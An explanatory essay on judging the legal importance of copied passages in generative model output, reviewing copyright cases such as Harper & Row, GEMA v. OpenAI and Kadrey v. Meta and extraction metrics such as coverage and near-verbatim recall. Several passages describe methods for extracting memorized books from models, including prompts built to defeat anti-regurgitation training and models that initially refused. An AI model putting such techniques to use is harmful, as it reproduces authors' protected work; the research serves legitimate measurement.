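# Measuring Qualitatively Important Copying in the Output of Generative Models

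## Why a short copied fragment can matter more than a long one

Generative models sometimes reproduce parts of the works they were trained on. Researchers usually measure this copying by its amount, reporting either the longest matching passage or the coverage, which is the share of a source work found copied in a model's outputs. Under copyright law, judges also consider qualitative substantiality, which is how important the copied part is to the source work. By that measure, a few sentences can matter more than several pages.

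A leading American example is the Supreme Court case *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Former President Gerald Ford had contracted with Harper & Row and Reader's Digest to publish his memoirs. The publishers then sold *Time* the right to print 7,500 words about his pardon of Richard Nixon before the book came out, for $25,000. Two or three weeks before the excerpt was due, an unidentified person brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, editor of the political magazine *The Nation*. Navasky hastily wrote a 2,250-word article from it, which appeared in April 1979. *Time* dropped its excerpt and refused to pay the remaining half of the fee.

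*The Nation* admitted to copying between 300 and 400 words of Ford's own language, about 13% of its article. The majority of the Court never stated the manuscript's length, but Justice Brennan, in dissent, put it at more than 200,000 words, so *The Nation* copied at most 0.2% of it.

The federal appeals court, which had overturned a trial judge's ruling against the magazine, had called this taking "infinitesimal". Justice O'Connor, writing for a majority of six, agreed that the quoted words were an insubstantial portion of the manuscript in absolute terms. But she sided with the trial judge, who had found that the magazine took "what was essentially the heart of the book." An editor at *Time* had described the pardon chapters as the most interesting and moving in the manuscript, and Navasky had chosen his quotations from among their most powerful passages. He testified that a plain summary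 could not convey the "absolute certainty" with which Ford expressed himself. The article used the quotations as its dramatic focal points. O'Connor also cited the 13%, reasoning that relying so heavily on someone else's words is evidence of their value.

The manuscript's unpublished status also counted against the magazine, as did harm to the market, which O'Connor called the most important element of the analysis, so nobody can say how far the "heart" finding decided the outcome by itself. Brennan objected to the finding because the trial judge had been describing everything *The Nation* took, including facts and ideas that no author owns. Much of a memoir's value may lie in its news, and a measure that counts a passage as important because it is newsworthy repeats the trial judge's mistake. Yet Brennan accepted that a court must evaluate substantiality in qualitative terms, and he conceded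 that six of the quotations had strong expressive content. All nine justices therefore treated importance as part of the test, but they disagreed about what made the passages important and whether a news report could justify using them.

### Protected expression, infringement and fair use

Copyright protects the original expression in a work, but not its ideas, facts or stock material. Anyone may report the fact that Ford pardoned Nixon, but Ford's description of Nixon in a hospital bed, which ends "I thought I had never seen anyone closer to death," is protected expression. The line between expression and idea is sometimes unclear. Justice O'Connor thought that "smoking gun", Ford's phrase for the White House tapes, might be inseparable from the idea it expressed.

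Infringement and fair use are separate questions. A copier infringes by taking enough protected expression without permission, and the US standard for "enough" is substantial similarity. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that federal appeals courts test for it in different ways. They also count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and a growing number of these concern outputs that resemble a copyrighted work.

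Fair use is a defence for copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. The statute lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount and substantiality of the portion used in relation to the whole work, and the effect on the market for the copied work. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) cautions that every factor plays some role, but how they interact is not always clear.

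The amount and importance of the copied material matter to both infringement and fair use. Fair use considers them together under its third factor. The "heart of the book" ruling falls under that factor because *The Nation* had conceded that its quotations infringed unless fair use excused them. The closest statement in the case about infringement itself is in a footnote to Brennan's dissent, which describes the substantiality of an appropriation as having "a quantitative and a qualitative aspect."

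The copied share also depends on which work it is measured against. The copied words make up at most 0.2% of Ford's manuscript but at least 13% of the article. The statute refers to the copyrighted work, and Brennan considered the majority's comparison with the article indirect evidence of quality at best. O'Connor did draw one firm rule from the statute, that a copier cannot excuse a taking by showing that it makes up little of the new work. Under that rule, two thousand original words in a chatbot's answer do not excuse one copied paragraph.

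### Tokens, surprisal and memorization

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It writes by estimating the probability of each possible next token and choosing one. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably pick the token "time" after "once upon a".

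Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a reference model gives the token, expressed in bits. After "once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 0.95 and "submarine" a probability of 0.001, so their surprisals would be about 0.07 bits and 10 bits. The surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

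A model memorizes a piece of training data when it stores the data in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a way that lets someone reproduce it. For example, when researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion only the name Ann Graham Lotz, it returned a photograph of her from its training data, slightly grainier and slightly shifted. This is an example of extraction, which means getting a model to output memorized data, usually to measure memorization.

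Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs memorized material, whether or not anyone tried to elicit it. According to the Stanford AI Lab, most language models with about seven billion weights will add "thank you very much" when given the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book through "perfectly normal".

None of these terms settles a legal question. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that a model might regurgitate an alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which nobody owns, or Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which they give as an example of a public domain work. They also show generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, England. The pictures copy no training image, so they are not evidence of memorization, but the recognizable character could still raise a copyright problem.

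### What length can and cannot measure

Researchers use the length of a matching passage both as evidence of copying and as a proxy for how much the copying matters. Length can be good evidence that copying happened but a poor measure of its importance.

A long match is evidence of copying because someone who has never seen a passage is unlikely to reproduce it by chance. The probability that such a person, writing on the same subject, matches the passage token for token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, so if the surprisals add up to S bits, the probability of a match is 2 to the power of −S, assuming that the reference model describes the writer's habits well. Fifty tokens at two bits each make 100 bits, or about one chance in 10^30. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*,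 Cooper (2026) similarly argues that each added word multiplies the ways in which the sentence could have continued. Anyone could write "two cups on the table" independently, but a match of 50 tokens (about 37 words), the usual minimum among researchers, is generally too long to be a coincidence.

Strictly, though, the probability of a chance match depends on total surprisal, which usually grows with length but can stay low in a long passage if the text is predictable. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B, an openly available language model, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in a training document. The sequence occurred only once in the training data, so the match looked like memorization from a single exposure, but a copy of the model saved before training reached that document produced the same text. An abbreviation such as SGOT leaves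 little choice about how to spell it out. Fifty tokens with a surprisal of a twentieth of a bit each would match by chance about one time in six.

Length can be evidence of copying, and it is easy to start treating it as a measure of importance without noticing. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of book copying, counted runs of more than twenty words as substantial. Cooper, who criticizes the study, quotes its remark that "longer verbatim sequences carry greater legal significance." People who release copyrighted text have made similar guesses for years. Henderson and colleagues list releases in runs of five words, in runs of eleven, and in excerpts of several pages, each length a rough estimate of what fair use allows.

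There is some reason to judge copying by its length. The statute names amount, a very long copy can replace the original in a way that one sentence seldom can, and counting words takes no expertise. But a word count can miss important copying, as the Ford quotations show. The Supreme Court printed the article in an appendix, with the matching manuscript passages in footnotes, so anyone can measure them. Three of Brennan's six strong quotations contain unbroken runs of 40 to 50 words. Everything else on his list comes in runs of 19 words or fewer, including Ford's judgment that pride and scorn for the weak had left Nixon without the "ability to tell the difference between right and wrong."

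A 37-word threshold and a 20-word threshold would both exclude that verdict on Nixon, but the 20-word threshold would keep a much longer, 31-word sentence in which Ford recounts Nixon's assurances that he had no part in Watergate. Brennan left that sentence off his list, and it fits his description of matter-of-fact reports of what other people had said, which he found "not rich in expressive content."

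Navasky admitted working from the manuscript, so the only open question was how important the copied words were. The length threshold is irrelevant to that question, though discarding the 19-word run would be reasonable for deciding whether he had seen the manuscript.

Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two rulings that contrast even more starkly. In 1982 a federal court in Texas held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was by itself enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Ten years earlier a federal appeals court had held that a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant", was not copyrightable. These are extreme cases, and the courts were answering different questions, one about how much the mug-maker had taken and the other about whether the phrase could be copyrighted. Still, a word count would rank the deodorant phrase above the one that infringed. Length can also mislead when the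 copied passage is long. Ten pages of *To the Lighthouse* in a model's output would be overwhelming evidence of memorization, but they would infringe nothing if the novel is in the public domain.

### The order of work

Measuring importance takes several steps, and their order matters because each determines what the next can count. The legal test comes first because it determines whether 300 copied words are compared with a 200,000-word manuscript or a 2,250-word article, and because courts outside the United States may treat short fragments differently. The next step is to find matching passages and rule out coincidence.

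Filtering then removes what the claimant does not own. In the Ford case, the appeals court set aside facts, government documents and other people's remarks, which left about 300 words. What remains is then compared with the source. The comparison has to cover plot, character and melody, because a copier may take a great deal of these without repeating a sentence or run of notes. Expert judgement is used where the comparison leaves room for opinion, as with the *Time* editor's view of the pardon chapters.

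Scoring comes after filtering, because a score computed on unfiltered text would give the news Ford reported the same weight as his prose. Brennan saw this error in the trial judge's "heart of the book" finding.

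## Choosing the legal test the measurement must serve

American judges once dismissed a copied run of three notes as too trivial, while a German court has found that copying fifteen words was infringement. The courts were considering different passages, and they also asked different questions. Depending on the country and the claim, a court may ask how much of the source was copied, how much that part matters to the source, whether people would recognize it, or whether the copy could replace the source in the market. A measurement suited to one of these questions can be useless for another, so an evaluator has to choose the question first.

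### Copying too small to count in the United States

US law ignores trivial (*de minimis*) copying, even when the copier admits it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule to music in *Newton v. Diamond* (2004). The Beastie Boys had sampled about six seconds of the jazz flautist James Newton's recording of "Choir", his piece for flute and voice, and looped the sample through their song "Pass the Mic". They had licensed the recording but not the composition, so Newton could sue only over the three notes he had written for that passage, C, D flat and C, sung over a held C on the flute.

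The judges compared the sample with Newton's piece, not with the Beastie Boys' song, where it recurs more than forty times. The three notes occur once in the score and last for about 2% of the recording. The judges saw no evidence that the passage was more important to "Choir" than any other. Newton's experts praised its unusual sound, but most of what they described came from his technique of singing and blowing at once, which was part of the recording the Beastie Boys had paid for. The majority concluded that an average audience would not recognize Newton's work as a composer in the sample, apart from his work as a performer, and ruled against him without a trial. Judge Graber dissented because she thought a jury could find the written notes distinctive on their own.

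An evaluator working under *Newton* therefore needs to measure what share of the source was copied and how important the passage is to the source, and needs evidence about whether ordinary listeners recognize the passage. Generated music makes the listening test harder because a model may imitate a singer's voice as well as the notes, and listeners may be recognizing only the voice. Playing both passages on a piano would isolate the composition.

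If Newton had owned the recording and sued over it, the result might have depended on where he sued. In *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005), a case about a two-second guitar chord, the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the *de minimis* rule to sampled recordings. The Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Bridgeport* in 2016, in a case about a horn hit of less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's "Vogue". Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, the importance of the copied sound doesn't matter, and an evaluator only has to show that the sound came from the recording. That is harder to show for a generative model than for a sampler, because the American right in a recording covers the recorded sounds and not imitations of them.

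Copying more than a *de minimis* amount does not by itself establish infringement. The claimant must still prove substantial similarity, and courts differ on which parts of that question go to experts and which to juries. The copier can also plead fair use, as *The Nation* did over Ford's memoirs.

### A substantial part in the United Kingdom

Under the UK statute, a person infringes by copying the whole of a work or "any substantial part of it". In *Ladbroke v. William Hill* (1964), Lord Reid wrote that whether a part is substantial depends much more on the quality of what someone took than on its quantity.

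The usual illustration, *Hawkes & Son v. Paramount Film Service* (1934), is thirty years older. Paramount had made a newsreel of the Prince of Wales opening a school, and its soundtrack included a band playing 28 bars of the march "Colonel Bogey", about twenty seconds of a piece that lasts about four minutes. The Court of Appeal held that this was a substantial part. The bars contained the main tune, by which people know the march, and Lord Justice Slesser thought them vital and essential to it despite their brevity.

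The evidence that quality mattered in *Hawkes* and *Newton* is in the judges' reasoning, which depended on the role of the copied part within the work. The outcomes alone do not quite show that importance outweighs length. Twenty seconds of "Colonel Bogey" is about 8% of the march, four times the share that the Beastie Boys took from "Choir", so a rule that treated anything above 5% as substantial would have produced the same two outcomes. To apply the judges' reasoning, an evaluator could check whether a passage carries the main theme, count how often the composer returns to it, or play it to listeners and ask them to name the piece.

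Recognition alone does not make a part substantial, though. Lord Pearce added in *Ladbroke* that a part with no originality of its own will not normally be substantial. A listener might identify a song from a stock drum fill, but nobody would own the fill. English judges have since restated the question in terms taken from the Court of Justice of the European Union, and now ask whether the copied part contains the author's own intellectual creation.

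### Recognizable creative elements in the European Union

The relevant EU directive gives authors control over reproduction "in whole or in part", without requiring the part to be "substantial". In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice explained how small the part can be. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its clients' keywords and kept each keyword with the five words on either side. The Court held that an eleven-word extract could be a reproduction in part if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether it did. Single words do not qualify, because the author's creativity lies in choosing, ordering and combining them.

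The extracts in *Infopaq* were eleven words long, but the case did not set an eleven-word rule, although people often cite it for one. Many eleven-word strings from a newspaper would fail the condition. The Court also worried that several keywords in one article would produce several extracts, which together may convey much more of the author's expression than any one of them. A chatbot that gives a different sentence of an article in each of forty answers raises the same problem, and an evaluator who scores each output separately would miss it.

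*Pelham* (2019) concerned sound recordings. The producer Moses Pelham had looped about two seconds of rhythm from the Kraftwerk track "Metall auf Metall" under a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. The Court of Justice held that even a very short sample reproduces part of a recording, unless the user has altered it so much that it is unrecognizable to the ear. The record producer's right protects an investment and does not depend on creativity, so it did not matter how important the two seconds were to the Kraftwerk track. An evaluator applying *Pelham* therefore needs to test whether the copied sound is recognizable by ear, whereas one applying *Infopaq* needs to judge creativity.

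In *Mio and konektra*, a December 2025 decision on two furniture disputes, the Court held that finding infringement requires determining whether the defendant has recognizably taken creative elements of the protected work. A similar overall impression does not settle the matter. An evaluator of text should therefore look for particular creative choices in the output rather than rely on a similarity score for the whole document. A chatbot's answer may be mostly invented, and so score low overall, yet reproduce one verse exactly. The share of the source copied is not decisive either, since a creative element can be recognizable whether it makes up a tenth of the work or a thousandth.

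### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A Munich court applied this approach to language models three weeks before the *Mio* judgment, relying on the advocate general's advisory opinion in that case. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men"). The ruling of the Munich Regional Court I, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o and went largely in GEMA's favour.

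For each song title, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics, the author, the chorus, and then the first and second verses. They switched off web search in the customized assistants they used, so the lyrics had to come from the model. They also described those assistants as experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The court compared the outputs with the originals, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, and found that the models had memorized the lyrics of all nine songs.

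OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. As a demonstration, its lawyers gave the chatbot thirteen puzzles with one-word answers, such as another word for "without breath" or the product of six and six. Strung together, the answers produced lines from "Atemlos" mixed with lines from "36 Grad". The court accepted that a user can provoke an output, but thought this demonstration only showed how different GEMA's prompts were. Writing a clue for each word supplies the text, while typing a song title supplies almost none of it, even if the assistant has instructions to recite lyrics.

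The outputs mixed real verses with whole verses that the model had generated and that were not in the originals. For five songs, the court thought the copying was so extensive that the original was undoubtedly recognizable. It examined the other four one by one, looking in each for at least one element that qualifies for copyright protection on its own and that a reader could still recognize in the output.

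The shortest passage was the opening of "Männer", four lines of German, fifteen words in all, which say that men hug, give security, cry in secret and need tenderness. LG München I found enough creativity in the repeated first word, the parallel construction and the tension between outward strength and inner fragility. It also found enough in the chorus of "36 Grad", 25 words about heat and dancing, because of its rhymes, its metre and its reversal of the saying that life is hard. The other two passages were the 34-word chorus of "Es schneit", a children's song about snow, and a verse and chorus of about 75 words from Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The model had reproduced all four word for word, apart from punctuation and small spelling changes, and the court held that the invented text around them did not make them unrecognizable.

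The researchers' usual minimum of about 37 words would have excluded three of the four passages, though the cut-off might be slightly lower for German, whose words may split into more tokens. A 20-word minimum would still have excluded "Männer". The court already knew that the lyrics were in the training data and had whole outputs to compare, so the ruling does not show that a fifteen-word match alone proves memorization. The judges assessed the copied part by its creativity rather than its length.

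The weak point of the ruling is how easily the court found creativity. Its account of "Männer" reads like literary criticism, and a skilled reader could write a similar paragraph about many advertising slogans. The judges did not compare the lines with other songs to see how common the parallel construction was. An evaluator can make that comparison and so support the finding with better evidence than the court did.

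The fifteen-word finding also comes from a court of first instance. The judges acknowledged that Germany's highest courts had not settled how far the reproduction right extends to language models. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) appeared.

That article covers GEMA's second victory in the same court, against the music generator Suno, on 31 July 2026. In its order, LG München I (2026) protected five whole songs and only the chorus of a sixth, so a chorus was again enough. The two cases differ most in how much effort GEMA needed to obtain the disputed outputs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a style and a title, but no melody, harmony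 or rhythm. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other songs.

The number of attempts affected one claim but not the rest. A provider makes a work available to the public, in the strict German sense, when people can get it at a time of their choosing. The judges held that someone who may have to ask 176 times has no such choice, but they still found infringement under a broader right of communication to the public. They also thought that one success in 176 could harm the market for the songs, since Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month. An evaluator should therefore report both the best match and how often a passage appears, because a lawyer may need either number. This judgment can also be appealed.

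### Fifty words in California

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), a federal court in California used the length of elicited text for a different purpose, to help decide whether Meta's training of its Llama models on books was fair use. A group of authors had sued over the use of their books. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), which compared the case with the first Munich ruling, quotes the court's finding. Meta had trained its models not to output memorized text, and even with prompts designed to defeat that training, an expert could get none of them to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. He counted this in Meta's favour under the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market, and ruled for Meta because the authors had no adequate evidence of harm.

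The fifty-word figure helped the defendant in *Kadrey*, while the fifteen-word figure contributed to the defendant's loss in Munich, mostly because the courts were answering different legal questions. A ceiling on the length of copied passages is a sensible measure for market substitution, since a reader will not skip buying a novel because a chatbot can recite two sentences of it. But the ceiling reveals little about whether those two sentences contain protected expression. Ford's 19-word verdict on Nixon, for example, would fall well under it. The Munich judges would have gone on to read the fifty words, but the judge in *Kadrey* did not need to read them because the claim was about training.

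The significance of a fifty-word ceiling also depends on the kind of work. Fifty words are 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel but a third of a 150-word lyric, which may include the entire chorus. A company that adopted fifty words as a general safety limit based on *Kadrey* could stay within it while reproducing the best-known part of most pop songs. A limit set as a percentage of the source would be better for judging substitution, but it would still ignore which part was copied.

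The expert found no prompt that yielded more than fifty words, but a better method might find one, so fifty words is not a true maximum. The figure describes the models and prompts that the expert tried. A report should give it with the number of attempts, the method and the books tested.

In the Suno case, the Munich court had to apply American fair use because the training had taken place in the United States. PPC Land reports that the judges distinguished *Kadrey*, the case against Meta, because it involved no substantially similar outputs, whereas GEMA had presented recognizable ones. On this reading, a few good examples of copied output can change the analysis of training as well as of outputs.

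### Whether memorization answers a legal question

These courts used evidence of memorization in different ways, and some scholars think they should rely on it less. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that under US law memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They reason that models memorize material that nobody owns (as in the list of US states) and can draw a protected character without copying any training image (as in the Darth Vader pictures).

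Haviv and colleagues connect this to a distinction American courts draw between thin and thick protection. After a court sets aside the unprotected elements of a work, the amount of original expression left determines how broad the protection is. A news report or a plain product photograph has thin protection, which covers only verbatim or nearly identical copying. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, so someone who rewrites it in new words can still infringe by keeping its characters, their relationships and the structure of the story.

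An evaluator should choose a detector according to how thick a work's copyright protection is. An exact-match search suits a news report, because only near-exact copying of it infringes. On a novel, the same search misses paraphrased scenes and borrowed characters, so finding no matches is weak evidence that nothing protected was copied. Haviv and colleagues add that thickness changes over time. Elements that everyone adopts can lose protection, while a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it. Fame alone does not weaken protection. An evaluator should therefore identify the date of the alleged copying and judge how common the expression was then.

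This scheme does not fully carry over to Europe. In *Cofemel* (2019), a case about clothing designs, the Court of Justice held that the extent of protection does not depend on how much creative freedom the author had. European judges can still reach similar results, since a work with few creative elements offers few for a copier to take, but they have no doctrine of thin protection. Such a doctrine might not have helped OpenAI with "Männer" anyway, because the model reproduced the four lines verbatim, and even thin protection covers verbatim copying. An American defendant would do better to argue that fifteen words were too small a part of the song.

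Cooper and Grimmelmann give memorization more legal weight. They count only near-exact copies of a substantial portion of a particular work as memorized, so regurgitated text is literal copying by definition. They also argue that the model itself is a "copy" under the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, with the help of a machine if necessary. They take no position on whether any such copy infringes.

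Neither side thinks that memorizing a phone number infringes copyright, and both accept that an output can. They disagree about whether the model itself can. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen, who proposed suing the toothpick industry because, if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into binary and then into English, you can read today's *New York Times*. In the joke, the text comes entirely from the prompt, which is the instruction for measuring the toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model is different because training has made it far better at producing some texts than others.

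Haviv and colleagues accept that a model holds information about its training data, but object that researchers use outside knowledge to get the data out, for example by prompting a model with passages of *The Great Gatsby* to extract more of it. A PDF counts as a copy because ordinary software opens it and displays the text. If the PDF is encrypted and nobody has the key, it contains the same information but arguably is not a copy. They think extraction resembles recovering a deleted file with special tools and prior knowledge, and they place much of the responsibility on the user who extracts the text.

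The Munich court (LG München I) rejected almost every part of this position. It held that a reproduction exists even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in November 2025, an English judge instead held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy. But as Taylor Wessing points out, Getty had no evidence that the model had memorized any of its copyright works, so the judge was not ruling on facts like those GEMA proved.

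Much of this disagreement is about how much of the output came from the prompt, which an evaluator can test by giving the same prompts to a reference model that has never seen the work. The reference model would solve OpenAI's thirteen puzzles and produce the same odd string of words, which shows that the clues contained the answer. If asked for the chorus of "36 Grad", it would almost certainly invent one. Whether similar output would arise without access to the original is one of the four questions Haviv and colleagues want evaluators to ask. The others are whether the output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, and whether it persists across varied prompts. This comparison separates text the model supplied from text the user supplied, but it cannot decide whether the weights are legally a copy.

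### What to measure under each test

Every row of the table assumes that the evaluator has already excluded material the claimant does not own.

| Test | Question | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|
| US, trivial copying (*Newton*) | Is the copied part significant to the source, and would an average audience recognize it? | Share of the source; the passage's role in it; recognition rate among ordinary listeners or readers |
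| US, fair use and market effect (*Kadrey*) | Could the output replace the source? | Longest passage and coverage obtained, as a share of the source, with the number and type of prompts |
| UK, substantial part (*Hawkes*) | Did the copier take a part that matters to the work and is original? | Importance and originality of the passage within the source |
| EU, works (*Infopaq*, *Mio*, *GEMA v. OpenAI*) | Does the output recognizably contain a creative element of the source? | Creativity of each matching passage, added up across outputs; whether readers still recognize it amid invented text |
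| EU, sound recordings (*Pelham*) | Can the ear recognize the sample? | Recognition rate for the sampled sound, whatever its length |
| Germany, model as a copy (*GEMA v. OpenAI*) | Does the model contain the work in reproducible form? | Match between output and training text under simple prompts, compared with a model that never saw the work |

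## Finding copied text and ruling out coincidence

Whichever legal test applies, an evaluator first has to find the passages that match the source and then show that the matches are more than coincidence. Researchers have several measures for doing this, most of them designed for books. The measures differ in what counts as a match and how long a match must be, so one evaluator may find half a book in a set of outputs while another, who requires longer matches, finds nothing.

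### Completing a passage from its opening

The standard test checks whether a model can finish a passage from its training data. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens, prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix) and compares what it writes next with the other 50 (the suffix). If the two are identical, the passage counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and AI companies often report it when they release a model. In these tests, the model usually picks the most probable token at every step, so each passage gets a single yes or no.

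Commercial chatbots normally choose at random among the probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce an exact copy one time and a garbled one the next. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy "careless people". They gave its first 16 words to Llama 1 30B, one of Meta's openly available models. One answer supplied the remaining 27 words exactly, ending with "let other people clean up the mess they had made." Another had the non-word "extraness" where Fitzgerald wrote "vast carelessness".

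A researcher who has the model's weights can calculate how often it would succeed, without running the prompt thousands of times. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed the method in 2025. Let q1 be the probability that the model gives to the first token of the suffix, q2 the probability of the second token given everything before it, and so on. The probability of the whole suffix is then

q = q1 × q2 × … × q50

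Because each factor is below one, q is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce all fifty only about once in 200 tries. Llama 1 30B had about a 35% probability of producing the *Gatsby* sentence, so a user would need fewer than three tries on average. With Microsoft's Phi 4, a user would need more than 62.

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries have at least a probability p of producing one exact copy:

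1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

For a 95% chance of getting the *Gatsby* sentence, n is 7 with Llama 1 30B and about 185 with Phi 4. The formula also applies to the Suno case, where GEMA needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos". If one success in 176 is typical, q is about 0.6%, and a user would need over 500 tries for a 95% chance of getting the song. But a single success is weak evidence of the true rate, so an evaluator should keep prompting until there are several successes.

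### How much of a book a model can produce

To measure a whole book, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues cut it into heavily overlapping windows of 100 tokens and calculated q for each. They then worked out the coverage at a chosen threshold, t:

coverage(t) = characters that lie in at least one suffix with q ≥ t, divided by all the characters in the book

At their lowest threshold, 0.1%, a user would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting the exact suffix. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by file-sharing. Meta has said it used Books3 to train the first Llama models. The first version of the study covered 50 books and 17 models, and the current one covers 200 books and 14 models.

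The results vary greatly by book and by model. The table shows coverage of two books at three thresholds for three models trained on Books3. One of the books, *Sandman Slim*, is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | q ≥ 1% | q ≥ 10% | q ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
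| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Averages hide how much memorization varies between books. Across randomly chosen passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6%, which a defendant could cite to show that memorization is rare. Its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An author who sues over one book therefore needs a measurement of that book, not an average or the result for *Harry Potter*.

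The researchers supplied 50 tokens of the true text for every window, so high coverage does not by itself mean that someone could read the whole book through the model. In a separate test on *Harry Potter*, they started from only the first line of the first chapter and got Llama 3.1 70B to write out almost the whole book, using a search method that keeps several candidate continuations at each step instead of one.

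### Matching outputs that drift from the source

Even a model that has memorized a book will drop a word or change a comma over thousands of words, and would then fail an exact-match test. Evaluators need a measure that tolerates small differences.

The simplest alternative is the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts. Dividing its length by the length of the source passage gives a score between 0 and 1. ROUGE-L, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of automatic summaries, instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

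Suppose the source reads "the old king slept beside the frozen river" and the output reads "the old king often slept near the frozen river". The longest common substring is three words, so the score is 3/8. The longest common subsequence is seven words: the, old, king, slept, the, frozen, river. ROUGE-L then takes the seven words as a share of the source (7/8, the recall) and as a share of the output (7/9, the precision), and combines them as

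F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.82. ROUGE-L recognizes the second sentence as a light rewording of the first, and the substring score mostly misses it.

A moderate ROUGE-L score between two long English texts may not indicate copying, because long texts on any subject share a long subsequence of words like "the", "and" and "of". The score also drops when exact copying is surrounded by a lot of invented text. If a chatbot reproduced fifteen words of a 150-word lyric in a 200-word answer and nothing else matched, the F1 score would be about 0.09. The Munich court found infringement in a fifteen-word passage of that kind.

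*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter measure for long outputs, called near-verbatim recall. The algorithm finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeats the search on either side of it until it has an ordered list of matching blocks. It joins neighbouring blocks separated by no more than two unmatched words and discards blocks shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards blocks shorter than 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the blocks that are left, divided by the number of words in the book. Text that the model reproduced out of order doesn't count.

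In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small differences from the book split the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet into six matching blocks. The first round of merging joined four of them, and the second joined the result with the other two into a block of 141 words, which counted toward the score. In a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the matching pieces were too short and too scattered to count, so the passage scored zero.

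Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening, usually a sentence or two, and then asked it to keep going. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while the other two at first refused. Claude also produced nearly all of one other book in copyright and two in the public domain, but most experiments yielded 10% or less. These figures mostly come from the best single runs, and settings differed between models, so they show that extraction was possible but can't be used to rank the models.

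A small percentage of a long book can also be a lot of text. The first *Harry Potter* book has about 77,000 words, so 4.0% of it is around 3,000 words, compared with the 300 to 400 words *The Nation* took from Ford's memoir.

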